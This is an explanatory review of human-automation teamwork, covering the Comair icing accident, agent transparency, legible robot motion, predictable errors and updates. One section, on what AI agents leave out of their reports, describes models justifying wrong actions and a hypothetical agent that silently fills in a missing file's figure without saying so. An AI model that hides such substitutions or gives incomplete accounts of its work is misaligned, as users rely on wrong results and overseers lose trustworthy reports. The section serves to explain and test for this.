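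The NTSB recorded that the control wheel swung from about 18 degrees right to 19 degrees left in those first two seconds. The force holding back the roll was gone. The pilots began to counter the roll within a second but never regained control, and all 29 people on board died.

The autopilot had worked normally throughout. The NTSB concluded that pilots flying by hand would probably have noticed the increasing force needed to hold the wheel, and would have sped up or taken other action in time. Two warnings that might have helped came too late. The stall warning was calibrated for a clean wing, and the bank angle warning was set at 50 degrees, which the aircraft passed only after the autopilot had disengaged.

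The NTSB blamed the accident mainly on the FAA's standards for flight in ice, and also faulted the crew for accepting such a low speed without extending the flaps. The FAA's *Embraer EMB-120RT* lists six earlier icing incidents with this type of aircraft. The autopilot's silent compensation was not the official cause, but it left the crew almost no time to react.

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, described a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power from an outer engine in 1985. The autopilot kept the aircraft straight until it could compensate no further, and the aircraft then rolled over and fell 31,500 feet before the crew regained control. Norman, a cognitive scientist, thought a first officer flying by hand would soon have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more".

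People do not always speak up, however. The first officer in the fuel leak exercise described earlier was also holding a badly balanced aircraft level, but told his captain that he had no trouble. Norman also describes a commuter flight that crashed in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer made the required calls and got no reply, but this captain rarely replied anyway. When United Airlines had captains feign subtle incapacitation in a simulator, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. Norman used such cases to argue that the problem is missing feedback, not automation itself.

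Pilots sometimes find their own ways to get this feedback. In March 2001, another Comair EMB-120 was cruising in icing conditions over Florida when its autopilot kept raising the nose as the aircraft slowed, then disconnected. The aircraft fell 7,000 feet. According to AINonline's *icing and autopilot related incidents* (2009), investigators learned that Comair pilots often kept a leg against the trim wheel so they could feel it move when the autopilot was raising the nose.

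### Why a single alarm threshold is not enough

The obvious remedy is an alarm. After the Detroit accident, the NTSB recommended a spoken warning whenever an aircraft banks or pitches further than its autopilot would ever command. The Comair autopilot's limit was about 25 degrees of bank, so the warning would have come at some point in the last 14 seconds. The NTSB thought this might have been enough. (It also wanted pilots of such aircraft to fly by hand whenever they switched on the anti-ice systems, which restores the feel of the controls but gives up the autopilot's help in bad weather.)

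That alarm is well chosen, because an autopilot that is in control should never exceed its own limit. Most quantities have no such natural boundary. Suppose an autopilot can turn the wheel up to 20 degrees. In smooth air it turns the wheel 2 degrees. Strong gusts raise that to 17 for about a second, and growing ice adds 2 degrees every minute. An alarm set at 10 degrees will sound with every strong gust, and the pilots will learn to ignore it. An alarm set at 18 won't sound in gusts, but in ice it will sound only one minute before the autopilot reaches its limit.

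A designer could make the alarm ignore brief peaks, but it would still sound for harmless lasting causes, such as a known difference in thrust between the engines, unless the designer had anticipated each one. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, give a hospital example. A marathon runner's resting heart rate can be below a monitor's alarm threshold, so the alarm keeps going off for a healthy patient. A nurse who can see the runner's usual heart rate beside the current one will know that the threshold is wrong for this person.

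The same approach works for the autopilot. *Control authority* is the amount of control movement available to it, and a display could plot how much it has used over the past ten minutes. After five minutes of icing, the pilots would see a line that had climbed steadily from 2 degrees to 12, with gusts showing as spikes above it. They could tell that the autopilot had 8 degrees left and would run out in about four minutes. They could see that something was getting worse without knowing that ice was the cause.

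Such a display would have given the Comair crew little warning, because the autopilot worked hard against the roll only in the last 14 seconds. In the minutes before that, the ice mostly changed the wings' lift and drag, which the position of the control wheel does not show. A system would have to compare the aircraft's actual performance with that of an ice-free aircraft to give minutes of warning.

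Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) proposed a system of this kind, which would estimate the effects of ice during flight and report them to the crew. Around 2010, NASA tested one called ICEPro, which estimated how ice had changed the aircraft and marked the remaining safe limits on the pilots' displays. In *Piloted Simulation to Evaluate the Utility of a Real Time Envelope Protection*, 14 pilots flew an approach in simulated ice with ordinary displays and 15 flew it with ICEPro. The ICEPro group had fewer potentially dangerous upsets and spent less time at risk of losing control, with no measurable increase in workload. All the pilots flew the same icing scenario, which the system's designers had anticipated, so the test provides little evidence about faults that nobody modelled.

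### Actions, reasons and expected results

A display can show a great deal besides how hard the automation is working. The most widely used scheme for deciding what to include comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency*, set out three levels, which correspond to perceiving a situation, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. For the hospital delivery robot, they might look like this:

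- **Level 1, current action and goal:** "Taking antibiotics to ward 6."
- **Level 2, reasoning:** "Using the east lift because the west lift is out of service."
- **Level 3, projected outcome:** "Expect to arrive at 2.20, or 2.30 if the lift is busy."

A level 1 message may be accurate but omit almost everything people need to know. For most of the Comair autopilot's last 14 seconds, it would have read "Turning left, holding 4,000 feet". Level 2 would have added that the autopilot was turning the wheel right to control a left turn, and level 3 that the autopilot would soon have to disconnect.

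Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) added the levels one at a time in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles, and a software agent offered two plans for each mission and marked one as its first choice. Each participant completed eight missions with level 1 alone, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three. In three of every eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because it lacked information, such as a change in the commander's intent. Someone who always accepted the first choice would have been right 62.5 per cent of the time.

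Participants chose the right plan more often as the researchers added levels. They also trusted the agent more and took no longer to respond, and neither their ratings nor the objective measures showed a higher workload. This was a good test because the agent was wrong often enough to expose people who simply agreed with it. But each level included the previous ones, so the experiment can't show whether a projected outcome would have been as useful without the reasoning.

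Showing an agent's reasoning can help people reject its bad suggestions, but too much detail can reduce the benefit. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) had participants guide a convoy of three vehicles while an agent suggested route changes. Its suggestions were right about two-thirds of the time. One group saw no reasoning, another saw the agent's reasons, and a third saw the reasons in more detail. People who saw the reasons performed better and accepted fewer bad suggestions than those who saw none. Those who saw the extra detail performed worse than the second group and accepted more bad suggestions. They may have taken the additional information as a sign of quality, or they may have been too busy to read it.

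In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 controlled experiments. When people judged an agent's proposals or supervised its work, transparency generally helped them understand the situation and perform better without adding to their workload. The results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had built the information into the main display. The review did not combine the experiments into one effect size, so it supports a benefit in these settings but does not estimate how large it is.

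Research on explaining AI decisions is less encouraging. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled experiments and found that people did better with an AI system that explained its answers than alone, but no better than people who received the answers without explanations. The benefit therefore seems to have come from the answers.

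These findings are compatible because people mostly do different tasks in the two kinds of experiment. A supervisor who learns that a vehicle will arrive ten minutes late can change her plan. Someone deciding whether to accept a single answer needs to know whether it is right, and an explanation helps only if it contains something she can check. A system with an explanation box will therefore not necessarily produce the gains found in Mercado's experiment.

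### Redesigned flight mode displays

Aircraft displays already show most of the level 1 information as mode annunciations, but pilots often fail to notice or interpret them. In *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance*, Li, Horn and colleagues (2020) tested a simple change to the Boeing 777's display.

To find out whether the automation is controlling the airspeed, a pilot using the ordinary display may have to go through five steps: read the autothrottle code, work out whether that mode controls speed, read the vertical path code if it does not, work out whether that mode does, and check that the autopilot is on. Li and colleagues instead marked the numbers that pilots already look at all the time. They put a green border around the airspeed, altitude or heading whenever the automation was controlling it.

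Twenty participants with 40 to 11,000 hours of flight experience watched a recorded landing approach with each display. They called out any change in the mode codes, along with changes in speed and altitude, a task meant to keep them busy. The mode codes changed six times, and most of the changes were unusual for a landing. On average, participants called out 3.5 of these changes with the ordinary display and 4.8 with the green borders. Ratings of mental demand fell from 58 to 51 on a 100-point scale.

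The border's position probably made the difference. Existing displays already highlight a new mode for ten seconds, but they highlight the code at the top of the screen. The boxes in Boeing's earlier research were also around the codes, and pilots still missed many changes.

The participants only had to notice that the text had changed, without saying what the change meant, and none of them was flying. When the automation stops controlling the airspeed, as it did on the Asiana flight at San Francisco, the green border disappears. The design would matter most in this case, but a missing border may be a poor way to tell a crew that they are now responsible for the speed, since pilots in the 737 experiment took minutes to notice a missing glideslope symbol. A differently coloured border for "not controlled" would be worth testing, though Li and colleagues warn that anything prominent can distract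 pilots from the rest of the display.

### Motion that people expect and motion that reveals a goal

A robot can also show its intentions by the way it moves. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that predictable motion and legible motion are different and can conflict. Roboticists had previously treated predictable motion as the way to show intentions.

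As with the nurse and the visitor in the hospital corridor, the difference lies in what the observer already knows. She infers the path from the goal in one case, and the goal from the path in the other:

```
Predictability:   goal               ->  expected path
Legibility:       path seen so far   ->  likely goal
```

To turn this into mathematics, Dragan and colleagues assumed that people expect efficient movement. Each path ξ has a cost C(ξ), which might be its length, and people expect cheap paths more than expensive ones:

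P(ξ | G) ∝ exp(−C(ξ))

The most predictable path to a goal G is therefore the one with the lowest cost. For legibility, suppose the robot started at S and has reached Q. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is heading for G depends on how sensible the movement so far would be if G were the goal:

P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(S to Q) − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G))

Here V(Q, G) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to G. The fraction compares the best complete path through Q with the best path from the start. If Q is a detour on the way to G, G is probably not the goal.

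The legibility of a whole path is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal, with more weight on early moments. If the movement lasts from time 0 to T:

legibility = ∫ P(G | path up to t) (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt

Suppose a robot hand starts at the edge of a table. Two cups stand 40 cm ahead of it, one 6 cm to the left of centre and the other 6 cm to the right. The robot's target is the right-hand cup, but the observer initially thinks both cups are equally likely. The penalty for a path is its length in centimetres.

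The direct path to the right-hand cup is a straight line of 40.4 cm. After moving 10 cm forward along it, the hand is 1.5 cm to the right of centre, 30.3 cm from the right-hand cup and 30.9 cm from the left-hand cup. The distance travelled so far is the same whichever cup is the goal, and both cups are equally far from the start, so these terms cancel. The odds in favour of the right-hand cup are therefore exp(30.9 − 30.3), or about 1.8 to 1, a probability of 64 per cent.

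On the second path, the hand swings out to 8 cm right of centre and then goes straight to the cup. At the same distance forward, the right-hand cup is 30.1 cm away and the left-hand cup 33.1 cm. The odds are now about 21 to 1.

| Distance forward | Direct path: probability of the right-hand cup | Wide path: probability of the right-hand cup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 50% | 50% |
| 10 cm | 64% | 95% |
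| 20 cm | 85% | 98% |
| 30 cm | 99% | Over 99% |

The wide path is more legible but 2.4 cm longer. According to the model, someone who already knew the goal would consider it about 11 times less likely than the direct path. She might wonder what the robot was avoiding.

In the 2013 paper, Dragan and colleagues showed people videos of a human hand, a moving dot and a two-armed robot reaching for one of two objects. As predicted, the motion that best matched people's expectations differed from the motion that best let them infer the goal.

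The model has no limit on exaggeration. In the model, the robot must be going to one of the two cups, so swinging out further always makes the right-hand cup more likely. But a real observer may decide that the robot is going somewhere else. Dragan and Srinivasa found this in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), which capped how far a path could depart from the expected one. Exaggeration helped people identify the goal within the cap, but beyond it they became less confident that they knew what the robot was doing.

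Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) tested whether legible motion helps people get work done, which videos do not show. In their study, *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, people prepared tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for a cup, and the participant had to work out which one to start collecting the right ingredients. Teams worked together most fluently with legible motion, followed by predictable motion. Motion planned only to reach the cup without hitting anything made coordination worse.

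This task favoured legible motion because participants had to infer the robot's goal, and inferring it early let them start sooner. If a robot takes cups in a fixed order, or displays its planned path before it moves, the person already knows where it is going, so a wide swing wastes time and may look odd. A direct path would suit a ward nurse who knows the delivery robot's timetable, while a visitor who has never seen the robot would benefit from the wider one. A robot that works around both has to compromise, perhaps by exaggerating its motion only where corridors divide.

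### What transparency costs

Every display, message and detour takes up some of a person's attention or time. Designers have had little practical guidance on how much is worth it. The heuristics that Jalaeian and colleagues published in December 2025 are a recent attempt to provide some. They drew on 120 articles and revised their list twice after trials with practitioners, first eight and then another thirteen, who used it to evaluate real designs. Of the 14 heuristics, these bear most directly on showing what a machine is doing:

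- Show the current mode, its goals, and the conditions under which the system will change to another.
- Let users predict what the automation will do next, and how its behaviour may itself change over time.
- Explain how the system works in general, including when it fails, and also how it reached its present decision.
- Show present data alongside past values and expected future ones.
- Interrupt no more forcefully than necessary.

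For the last of these, Jalaeian and colleagues rank displays by *assertiveness*. The mildest show information neutrally or highlight part of it. Stronger ones recommend something, interrupt until the user responds, or block the work, and the strongest take control. A forceful message gets attention but does more harm when it is wrong. The Comair autopilot had no signals between the mild and forceful ends of this scale. It moved the control wheel, which nobody had a particular reason to watch, and then sounded an alarm and disconnected.

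Another heuristic is to show the data behind a conclusion as well as the conclusion, because automation cannot report an error it has not detected. For example, a self-driving car may treat mud on its sensors as an obstacle. If it displays what its sensors are picking up, a passenger who sees an empty road ahead can notice the mismatch.

Jalaeian and colleagues say that the heuristics still need testing in practice. The practitioners judged whether the wording was clear and whether a design followed each heuristic. Nobody has yet shown that designs that follow more of the heuristics lead to better work, and some of the heuristics are hard to follow together. A screen that explained both the system in general and the current decision, and also showed past and expected values, would soon be full.

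Explanations can also make people trust a machine more without helping them judge it. This is more troublesome than clutter or workload, which are at least easy to notice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, in which people classified reviews or answered law school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the joint result.

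Trust is a poor measure of whether a transparent design works. In Mercado's experiment, trust rose along with correct choices, but in Bansal's it would have risen without any improvement in choices. A designer can tell these outcomes apart only by including cases in which the machine is wrong and counting how often people reject its advice.

### What AI agents leave out of their reports

AI agents built on language models usually describe their work in writing, which may be all the user reads. Writing is a flexible way to convey actions, reasons and expected results, but agents can produce it easily whether or not the work went well. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) found that when prompts treated an agent's wrong actions as correct, older language models justified those actions 80 to 95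 per cent of the time.

An omission can mislead as much as a bad justification. Suppose a manager asks an agent to total last month's sales from 12 regional files. One file is missing, so the agent uses that region's figure from the month before and delivers a table with all 12 rows. This is another case of silent compensation, because the agent has worked around a fault and the result looks normal. The manager finds out when somebody relies on the wrong number. The agent's log may record the missing file, but that information is easy to miss, as the position of the Comair control wheel was.

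An agent could become better behaved while becoming less observable. Suppose a new version takes fewer forbidden actions than the old one but reports missing files less often. A company that tested only the agent's actions would record an improvement, even though a manager would be more likely to rely on a wrong total.

The company could test for this by removing a file and checking whether the agent's report mentions it. If the agent notices missing files but does not mention them by default, an instruction to report them may be enough. If it does not notice them, the instruction will not help, and the company will need a separate check on which files the agent opened.

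Asking an agent to report every difficulty would bring back the problem of an alarm whose threshold is set too low. A long task may involve hundreds of failed searches and repeated attempts, nearly all of them irrelevant to the user. A better rule is to report anything that would change how the user uses the result. The manager needs a note on the row with the substituted figure, because she may be about to use it to set that region's budget, but the agent can leave out a connection that dropped and recovered.

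## What predictable behaviour and predictable errors do for joint performance

Designers can make a machine easier to predict by improving its displays and reports, or by changing its behaviour so that it acts, or at least fails, in ways people can foresee. To measure how much changing the behaviour helps, researchers need to compare machines that perform equally well alone but differ in predictability, and assess how well each performs with a person. Few experiments do both.

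### A game with agents that aim badly

In *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021) asked 30 people to defend cities from falling missiles in a video game. An agent aimed the gun, but participants could take over the aiming at any moment, and only they could fire. At the hardest level a new missile appeared every second, so participants had no time to review each of the agent's choices.

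The researchers built four imperfect agents and tested them in simulations without a person, where the two reliable agents hit about 70 per cent of the missiles and the two unreliable ones about 30 per cent. (One passage of the paper swaps the labels, but the results make sense only with the labels used here.) One agent in each pair always aimed to the same side of the target, such as above and to the right, with some random error added. The other's errors were entirely random. A fifth agent aimed perfectly.

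Each participant played alone first and then with all five agents in varying order, for three 90-second rounds each.

| Agent | Missiles destroyed | Seconds per round that the participant spent aiming | Workload rating | Trust (1 to 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 25.1 | – | – |
| Reliable, predictable | 82% | 5.3 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Reliable, unpredictable | 72% | 10.6 | 11.6 | 6.3 |
| Unreliable, predictable | 60% | 24.2 | 14.6 | 2.2 |
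| Unreliable, unpredictable | 58% | 27.7 | 15.5 | 2.2 |
| Perfect | 98% | 1.0 | 4.8 | 10.6 |

With the reliable agents, predictability raised performance by ten percentage points. Participants also spent half as long correcting the predictable agent, found the work easier and trusted the agent more. Presumably someone who has seen the gun aim high and right several times knows what adjustment to make, whereas they have to spot a random error afresh each time. Since participants did better while correcting less, they may also have learned to time their shots to suit the agent's aim.

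With the unreliable agents, predictability helped very little. It reduced workload slightly, but the two-point difference in missiles destroyed was not statistically significant, and trust was the same. Participants did worse with either of these agents than they had alone, although the drop in missiles destroyed was significant only with the unpredictable one. They also spent more time aiming with the unpredictable agent than with no agent. Because everyone played alone first, any benefit from practice would have favoured the rounds with agents, so the agents may have harmed performance more than these results show.

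The researchers checked that the agents in each pair did not differ significantly when playing alone, but two agents can hit the same number of missiles and still make errors that are not equally easy to correct. A small, steady offset may need less correction than an occasional wide miss, whether or not the participant can predict it. Some of the ten points may therefore come from the size of the errors rather than their predictability.

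Trust ratings correlated more strongly with the time participants spent correcting the agent (−0.80) than with the share of missiles destroyed (0.61). People may judge an agent partly by how much work it creates for them, which can differ from how much it helps.

### Learning where a system goes wrong

The missile game required continuous adjustment. In a lot of work with AI, a person instead receives a recommendation and either accepts it or handles the case herself, so she most needs to know the system's error boundary.

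In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn to predict an AI system's errors. In their game, objects travel along an assembly line and a program called Marvin labels each as defective or not. The player can accept the label or press a button that computes the right answer. Accepting a correct label earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one loses 16, and computing earns nothing. The researchers chose the rule for defects at random, so players had no prior expertise and could earn money only by learning when to trust Marvin.

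The payments determine how sure a player should be before accepting. If Marvin has a probability *p* of being right about an object, accepting its label earns on average

4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents,

which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. Suppose Marvin is right about 80 objects in 100. If its errors are scattered, accepting every label earns nothing overall. If all 20 errors are on small circles, a player who knows this can accept the other 80 labels and earn $3.20. Marvin's accuracy is the same in both cases.

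Learning the pattern of errors takes time and money. One player faced a Marvin that failed on every small circle. She first learned to distrust it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. After learning to distrust it on those too, she made a mistake on another red one before working out that colour made no difference. She made most of her wrong decisions before about round 45.

Bansal and colleagues varied what players had to learn, with 25 online workers in each condition:

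- **Separate exceptions.** Teams scored lower when Marvin failed on two kinds of object, such as red squares and small circles, than when it failed on one.
- **Consistency.** In some versions Marvin failed on only 85 or 70 per cent of the objects fitting the description, and never on others. Players still moved towards the best choices with practice, though the pattern was harder to learn. When Marvin also failed on 15 per cent of all other objects, they hardly improved, and only about half of them chose correctly.
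- **Visible features.** Scores generally fell as objects gained more features, because players had more possible patterns to consider.

How easy an error boundary is to work with seems to depend more on the number of separate exceptions than on the length of each one. When Marvin had only one kind of exception, scores rose as the description gained features. "Small red circles" covers fewer objects than "small circles", so a player who learns it gives up less.

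Players may have learned the inconsistent errors poorly partly because the payments gave them little incentive to learn, as well as because the pattern was difficult. When Marvin failed on 15 per cent of ordinary objects, accepting its label for one of them earned only 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents when it never failed on them. A player who gave up and always pressed the button therefore lost little.

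Bansal and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who were not trying. This probably removed some who tried and failed to learn, so the results may make error boundaries look easier to learn than they are. Other researchers have been slow to add evidence. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026), a human factors paper, still describes little earlier research comparing patterns of AI errors.

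### How a less accurate system can make a better team

Marvin's players could get the right answer by pressing a button. Usually, though, the person who takes over can also be wrong, so whether predictable errors help depends on how well they handle the cases the machine gets wrong.

Suppose a clerk processes 100 invoices with system A, which reads 90 correctly. All ten of its errors are on handwritten invoices, and there are no other handwritten ones. The clerk gets 70 per cent right in any set of invoices she does herself. She takes the ten handwritten ones, gets seven right and accepts the rest:

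90 + (0.7 × 10) = 97 right.

System B reads 94 invoices correctly, but its six errors are scattered and unmarked. If the clerk redoes an invoice at random, she replaces a 94 per cent chance of a right answer with a 70 per cent chance. Her best policy is to accept everything, which leaves the team at 94, a worse result than with the less accurate system.

This assumes that the clerk knows the pattern, recognises every handwritten invoice, leaves the others alone, and is as accurate with handwriting as with anything else. The table changes one assumption at a time.

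| What changes | Right with system A and the clerk | Compared with 94 for system B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97 | Better |
| She gets only 4 of the 10 handwritten invoices right | 94 | Equal |
| She recognises only 5 of the 10 | 93.5 | Worse |
| She also redoes 15 invoices that A had read correctly | 92.5 | Worse |
| There are 20 handwritten invoices and A reads half of them correctly | 94 | Equal |
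| There are 40 handwritten invoices and A reads 30 of them correctly | 88 | Worse |

For the first three rows, let *r* be the share of handwritten invoices she recognises and *p* the share of those she gets right. The team then gets 90 + 10*rp* right, so A is better only if *rp* is more than 0.4.

The second row is the most worrying in practice, because a case that a machine gets wrong is often hard for a person too. If the handwriting is nearly illegible, the clerk's 70 per cent average is a poor guide to how well she will read it. In the last row, she has correctly noticed that all of A's errors are on handwritten invoices. But A still reads 75 per cent of those correctly and she would manage only 70, so taking them over reduces the number of right answers from 90 to 88. A person should take over a type of case only when she is better at it than the machine, however many of the machine's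 errors are of that type.

Scattered errors also do less harm when a person can spot them in the output. If each of B's six errors produced a total that obviously did not add up, the clerk could redo those six invoices and the team would get about 98 right. A large enough advantage in accuracy can also outweigh predictability. If B read 98 invoices correctly, A and the clerk would do better only if the clerk got more than 80 per cent of the handwritten ones right.

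Bansal and colleagues draw the practical conclusion that a developer choosing between two models should estimate how many errors people will miss with each, and may do well to give up a little accuracy for errors that are easier to anticipate. The invoice example supports this, but it also shows how much a developer would have to know about the users. (It also leaves out the clerk's time. She does ten invoices herself with A and none with B.)

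### Updates that break what users have learned

What the clerk knows about system A applies only to the version she learned it from. In a companion study, also from 2019, Bansal and colleagues found that updating to a more accurate system can lower a team's performance if the new version fails on cases where users had learned to trust the old one. They borrowed the term *backward compatibility* from software engineering and measured it as

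(cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right).

Suppose the supplier replaces A with a version that reads 94 of the 100 invoices correctly. It can now read handwriting, but it fails on six ordinary invoices that A read correctly, so its compatibility is 84/90, or 93 per cent. The clerk does not know this, so she still does the ten handwritten invoices herself and gets seven right. She accepts the machine's readings of the other 90, of which 84 are right. The machine reads four more invoices correctly than before, but the team's total drops from 97 to 91.

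In time she may notice that the new version can read handwriting. If she then accepts everything, the team reaches 94, still three below where it started. More experience won't recover those three unless the new errors also follow a pattern she can learn.

A fully compatible update would instead correct four of the ten handwriting errors and add no new ones. If the clerk changed nothing, the team would stay at 97 rather than do worse. To reach about 98, she would have to learn which handwriting still caused trouble and redo only those six invoices.

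Developers can encourage compatibility by penalising a new model more heavily during training for errors on cases that the old one got right. This may reduce accuracy somewhat, because the most accurate new model may get some of those cases wrong. Developers could also tell users which kinds of case the new model handles differently. A statement that accuracy has risen from 90 to 94 per cent would not help the clerk, who needs to know about the handwriting and the six ordinary invoices.

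Someone who switches to a different supplier's language model faces much the same problem. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, models with similar overall scores could have different strengths and weaknesses. For example, GPT-6 Astra was worse than Qwen 3.8 Max at recognising colours, despite being stronger overall. A user who had learned to rely on Qwen for colours might not think to check GPT-6 Astra's answers about them after switching.

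### Whether people can foresee a language model's errors

Marvin's errors could be described briefly. It is much harder to describe when language models make errors, partly because their errors don't follow human ideas of difficulty. We assume a colleague who can prove a theorem can also count the mugs on a table, but that assumption may not hold for a language model.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on questions where this assumption is likely to fail. They wrote 544 prompts that are easy for people and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four, each built around one original question.

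The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the prompts correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to succeed every time across a family. As a rough comparison, a model that is right 97 per cent of the time would pass 97 per cent of families if it always failed on some families and never on others. If its failures fell at random, it would succeed four times in a row about 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴). The observed 85.8 per cent is much closer to the random case. A user who has seen a model answer one of these questions correctly therefore has limited grounds for trusting its answer to the next.

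There was a broader pattern, since 73 per cent of wrong answers involved visual perception. A user could make it a rule to check anything a model has read from a picture. Most of what she checked would be right, but here the unnecessary checks would only waste time. People find these questions easy, so she is unlikely to replace a right answer with a wrong one. The questions are not a sample of ordinary use, so the failure rates do not show how often she would catch an error.

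Some failures are more consistent. In *HumanSightBench*, the best model got 27.5 per cent of the counting items right and the worst 4.6 per cent. Anyone using these models for similar tasks can adopt a simple rule of doing the counting herself. But "models cannot count" would be too broad a rule, because Kelly and colleagues' exam also includes counting questions, and the best models got nearly all of its prompts right.

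Benchmarks can reveal such patterns, but most users form their expectations from their own experience. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied such expectations in quiz tournaments, where 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI agents. The players knew the agents only by nicknames and had to judge them by their behaviour.

In one type of question, any player or agent could interrupt the reader to answer. A wrong answer could cost points and shut out the whole team. Players could mute an agent between questions, which stopped it from interrupting for the rest of the game. In one match, an agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 per cent confidence after an opening clue about a man in a colourful top hat. The correct answer was Christ, and the agent's teammates muted it at once.

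Muting agents worked fairly well. Gor and colleagues estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have by leaving their agents on, and that teams captured 79 per cent of the gain available to someone who knew every answer in advance. But teams chose the best moment for only 9 per cent of their mutings, and 73 per cent came too late, when the agent might already have lost them points. People who learn only from outcomes will find some delay hard to avoid, because they have to see errors before they can predict more.

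The agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team would mute it, so players were mostly estimating an error rate. They also muted agents more often on topics where agents did worse, such as music and spatial reasoning. Topic is a rough error boundary, but the mute button gave players little chance to use a finer one. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since overtaken these, so the agents' error rates are out of date, but there is less reason to think players would now need fewer examples to learn a new agent's weaknesses.

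In the other type of question, each team gave its own answer and then saw answers from two agents, with confidence scores and explanations. When people and agents disagreed, the confidence scores were little better than chance at showing who was right. Teams had particular trouble when one agent gave the same wrong answer as the team and the other gave the right one. In those cases, they failed to adopt the right answer 64.5 per cent of the time.

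Agreement between models can mislead people who rely on it because they don't know a system's error boundary, even when the models are newer ones. In *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, an audit of research on human-AI teams, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each sort 86 papers twice. All four runs agreed on whether and how 53 of the papers should count as evidence, but 17 of those decisions (32 per cent) differed from the ones the researchers made after reading the full texts. The models had seen only titles, abstracts and similar details, so this was not a fair test of how well they read, but it does show that several models can agree because they all lack the same information.

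Explaining how a system works may not help users learn the boundary faster. In *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026), 48 people with little experience of AI writing assistants used one to write a cover letter. Half watched a video about how to use the assistant, and the other half also learned how it worked. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of its suggestions. The second group understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors.

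One should not read too much into this. An earlier pilot with eight people had the opposite result, with flawed suggestions making up 11 per cent of those accepted by people who knew how the assistant worked and 22 per cent of those accepted by the others. The planted mistakes were also unlike those of a real language model, which seldom misspells a word, so someone who understood the technology had good reason not to look for them. Still, the video taught people only how the system produced its answers, which is different from knowing which answers will be wrong.

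People also have expectations of an agent before they use it. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, reviewed the marketing of 102 products sold as AI agents, then watched 31 newcomers try two of them, Operator and Manus, on tasks such as planning a holiday. Participants mostly completed the tasks, which were deliberately simple, but the agents' abilities often did not match what participants had expected.

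None of these studies had people forecast, before each request, whether a model would succeed. The muting decisions come closest, but a player can reasonably leave an agent on even when she expects it to get the next question wrong. Comparing such forecasts with the model's results would separate what people know about its errors from how willing they are to take a risk.

### Which result counts as an improvement

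A team's score means little without a baseline. If the clerk alone gets 70 of 100 invoices right, system A alone gets 90, and the two together get 85, a report could truthfully state either that AI raised her accuracy or that she lowered the system's.

In the missile game, the researchers measured how well people and agents performed alone as well as together. Participants alone destroyed 64 per cent of missiles, and the reliable agents alone destroyed about 70 per cent. Teams with the unpredictable reliable agent destroyed 72 per cent, well above the person alone but hardly better than the agent alone. Teams with the predictable reliable agent destroyed 82 per cent, clearly above both. People benefited from a reliable agent whether or not it was predictable, but they added much to what it could do alone only when it was predictable. Teams with the unreliable agents destroyed 58 to 60 per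 cent, about twice what those agents managed alone but less than people managed without them.

In the quiz tournaments, teams also did better than either the people or the agents alone. In 5.5 per cent of cases, they found the right answer when neither side had it at first. But the question writers had chosen material so that each side's strengths could make up for the other's weaknesses. A team has less to gain when both sides fail on the same questions.

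Many published comparisons use only one of these baselines. Schemmer and colleagues' meta-analysis, for example, found that people performed better with the systems than alone, but this does not show whether they improved on the systems' answers. If a system is much more accurate than its users, they can do better than they would alone by accepting everything it recommends.

The loose use of "team" that Hughes and Habli found also makes it harder to combine results. In their audit, Shi and colleagues read 86 papers in full. Of the 27 that studied one person with one AI, 14 described their results in terms such as teamwork or coordination, as did 20 of 23 studies of several people working together with AI. One paper studied endoscopists who reviewed videos with AI advice, and another studied four-person intensive care teams working with an AI agent. A reviewer who averaged their results might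 conclude that AI improves clinical teamwork, but only the intensive care study observed clinicians coordinating with one another. After reading the 74 papers that looked at first like direct evidence about human-AI teaming, Shi and colleagues found that 36 were not.

Shi and colleagues did not check whether each study had measured how the person and the machine each performed alone. A reviewer would also need that information to decide whether the teams had outperformed their members.

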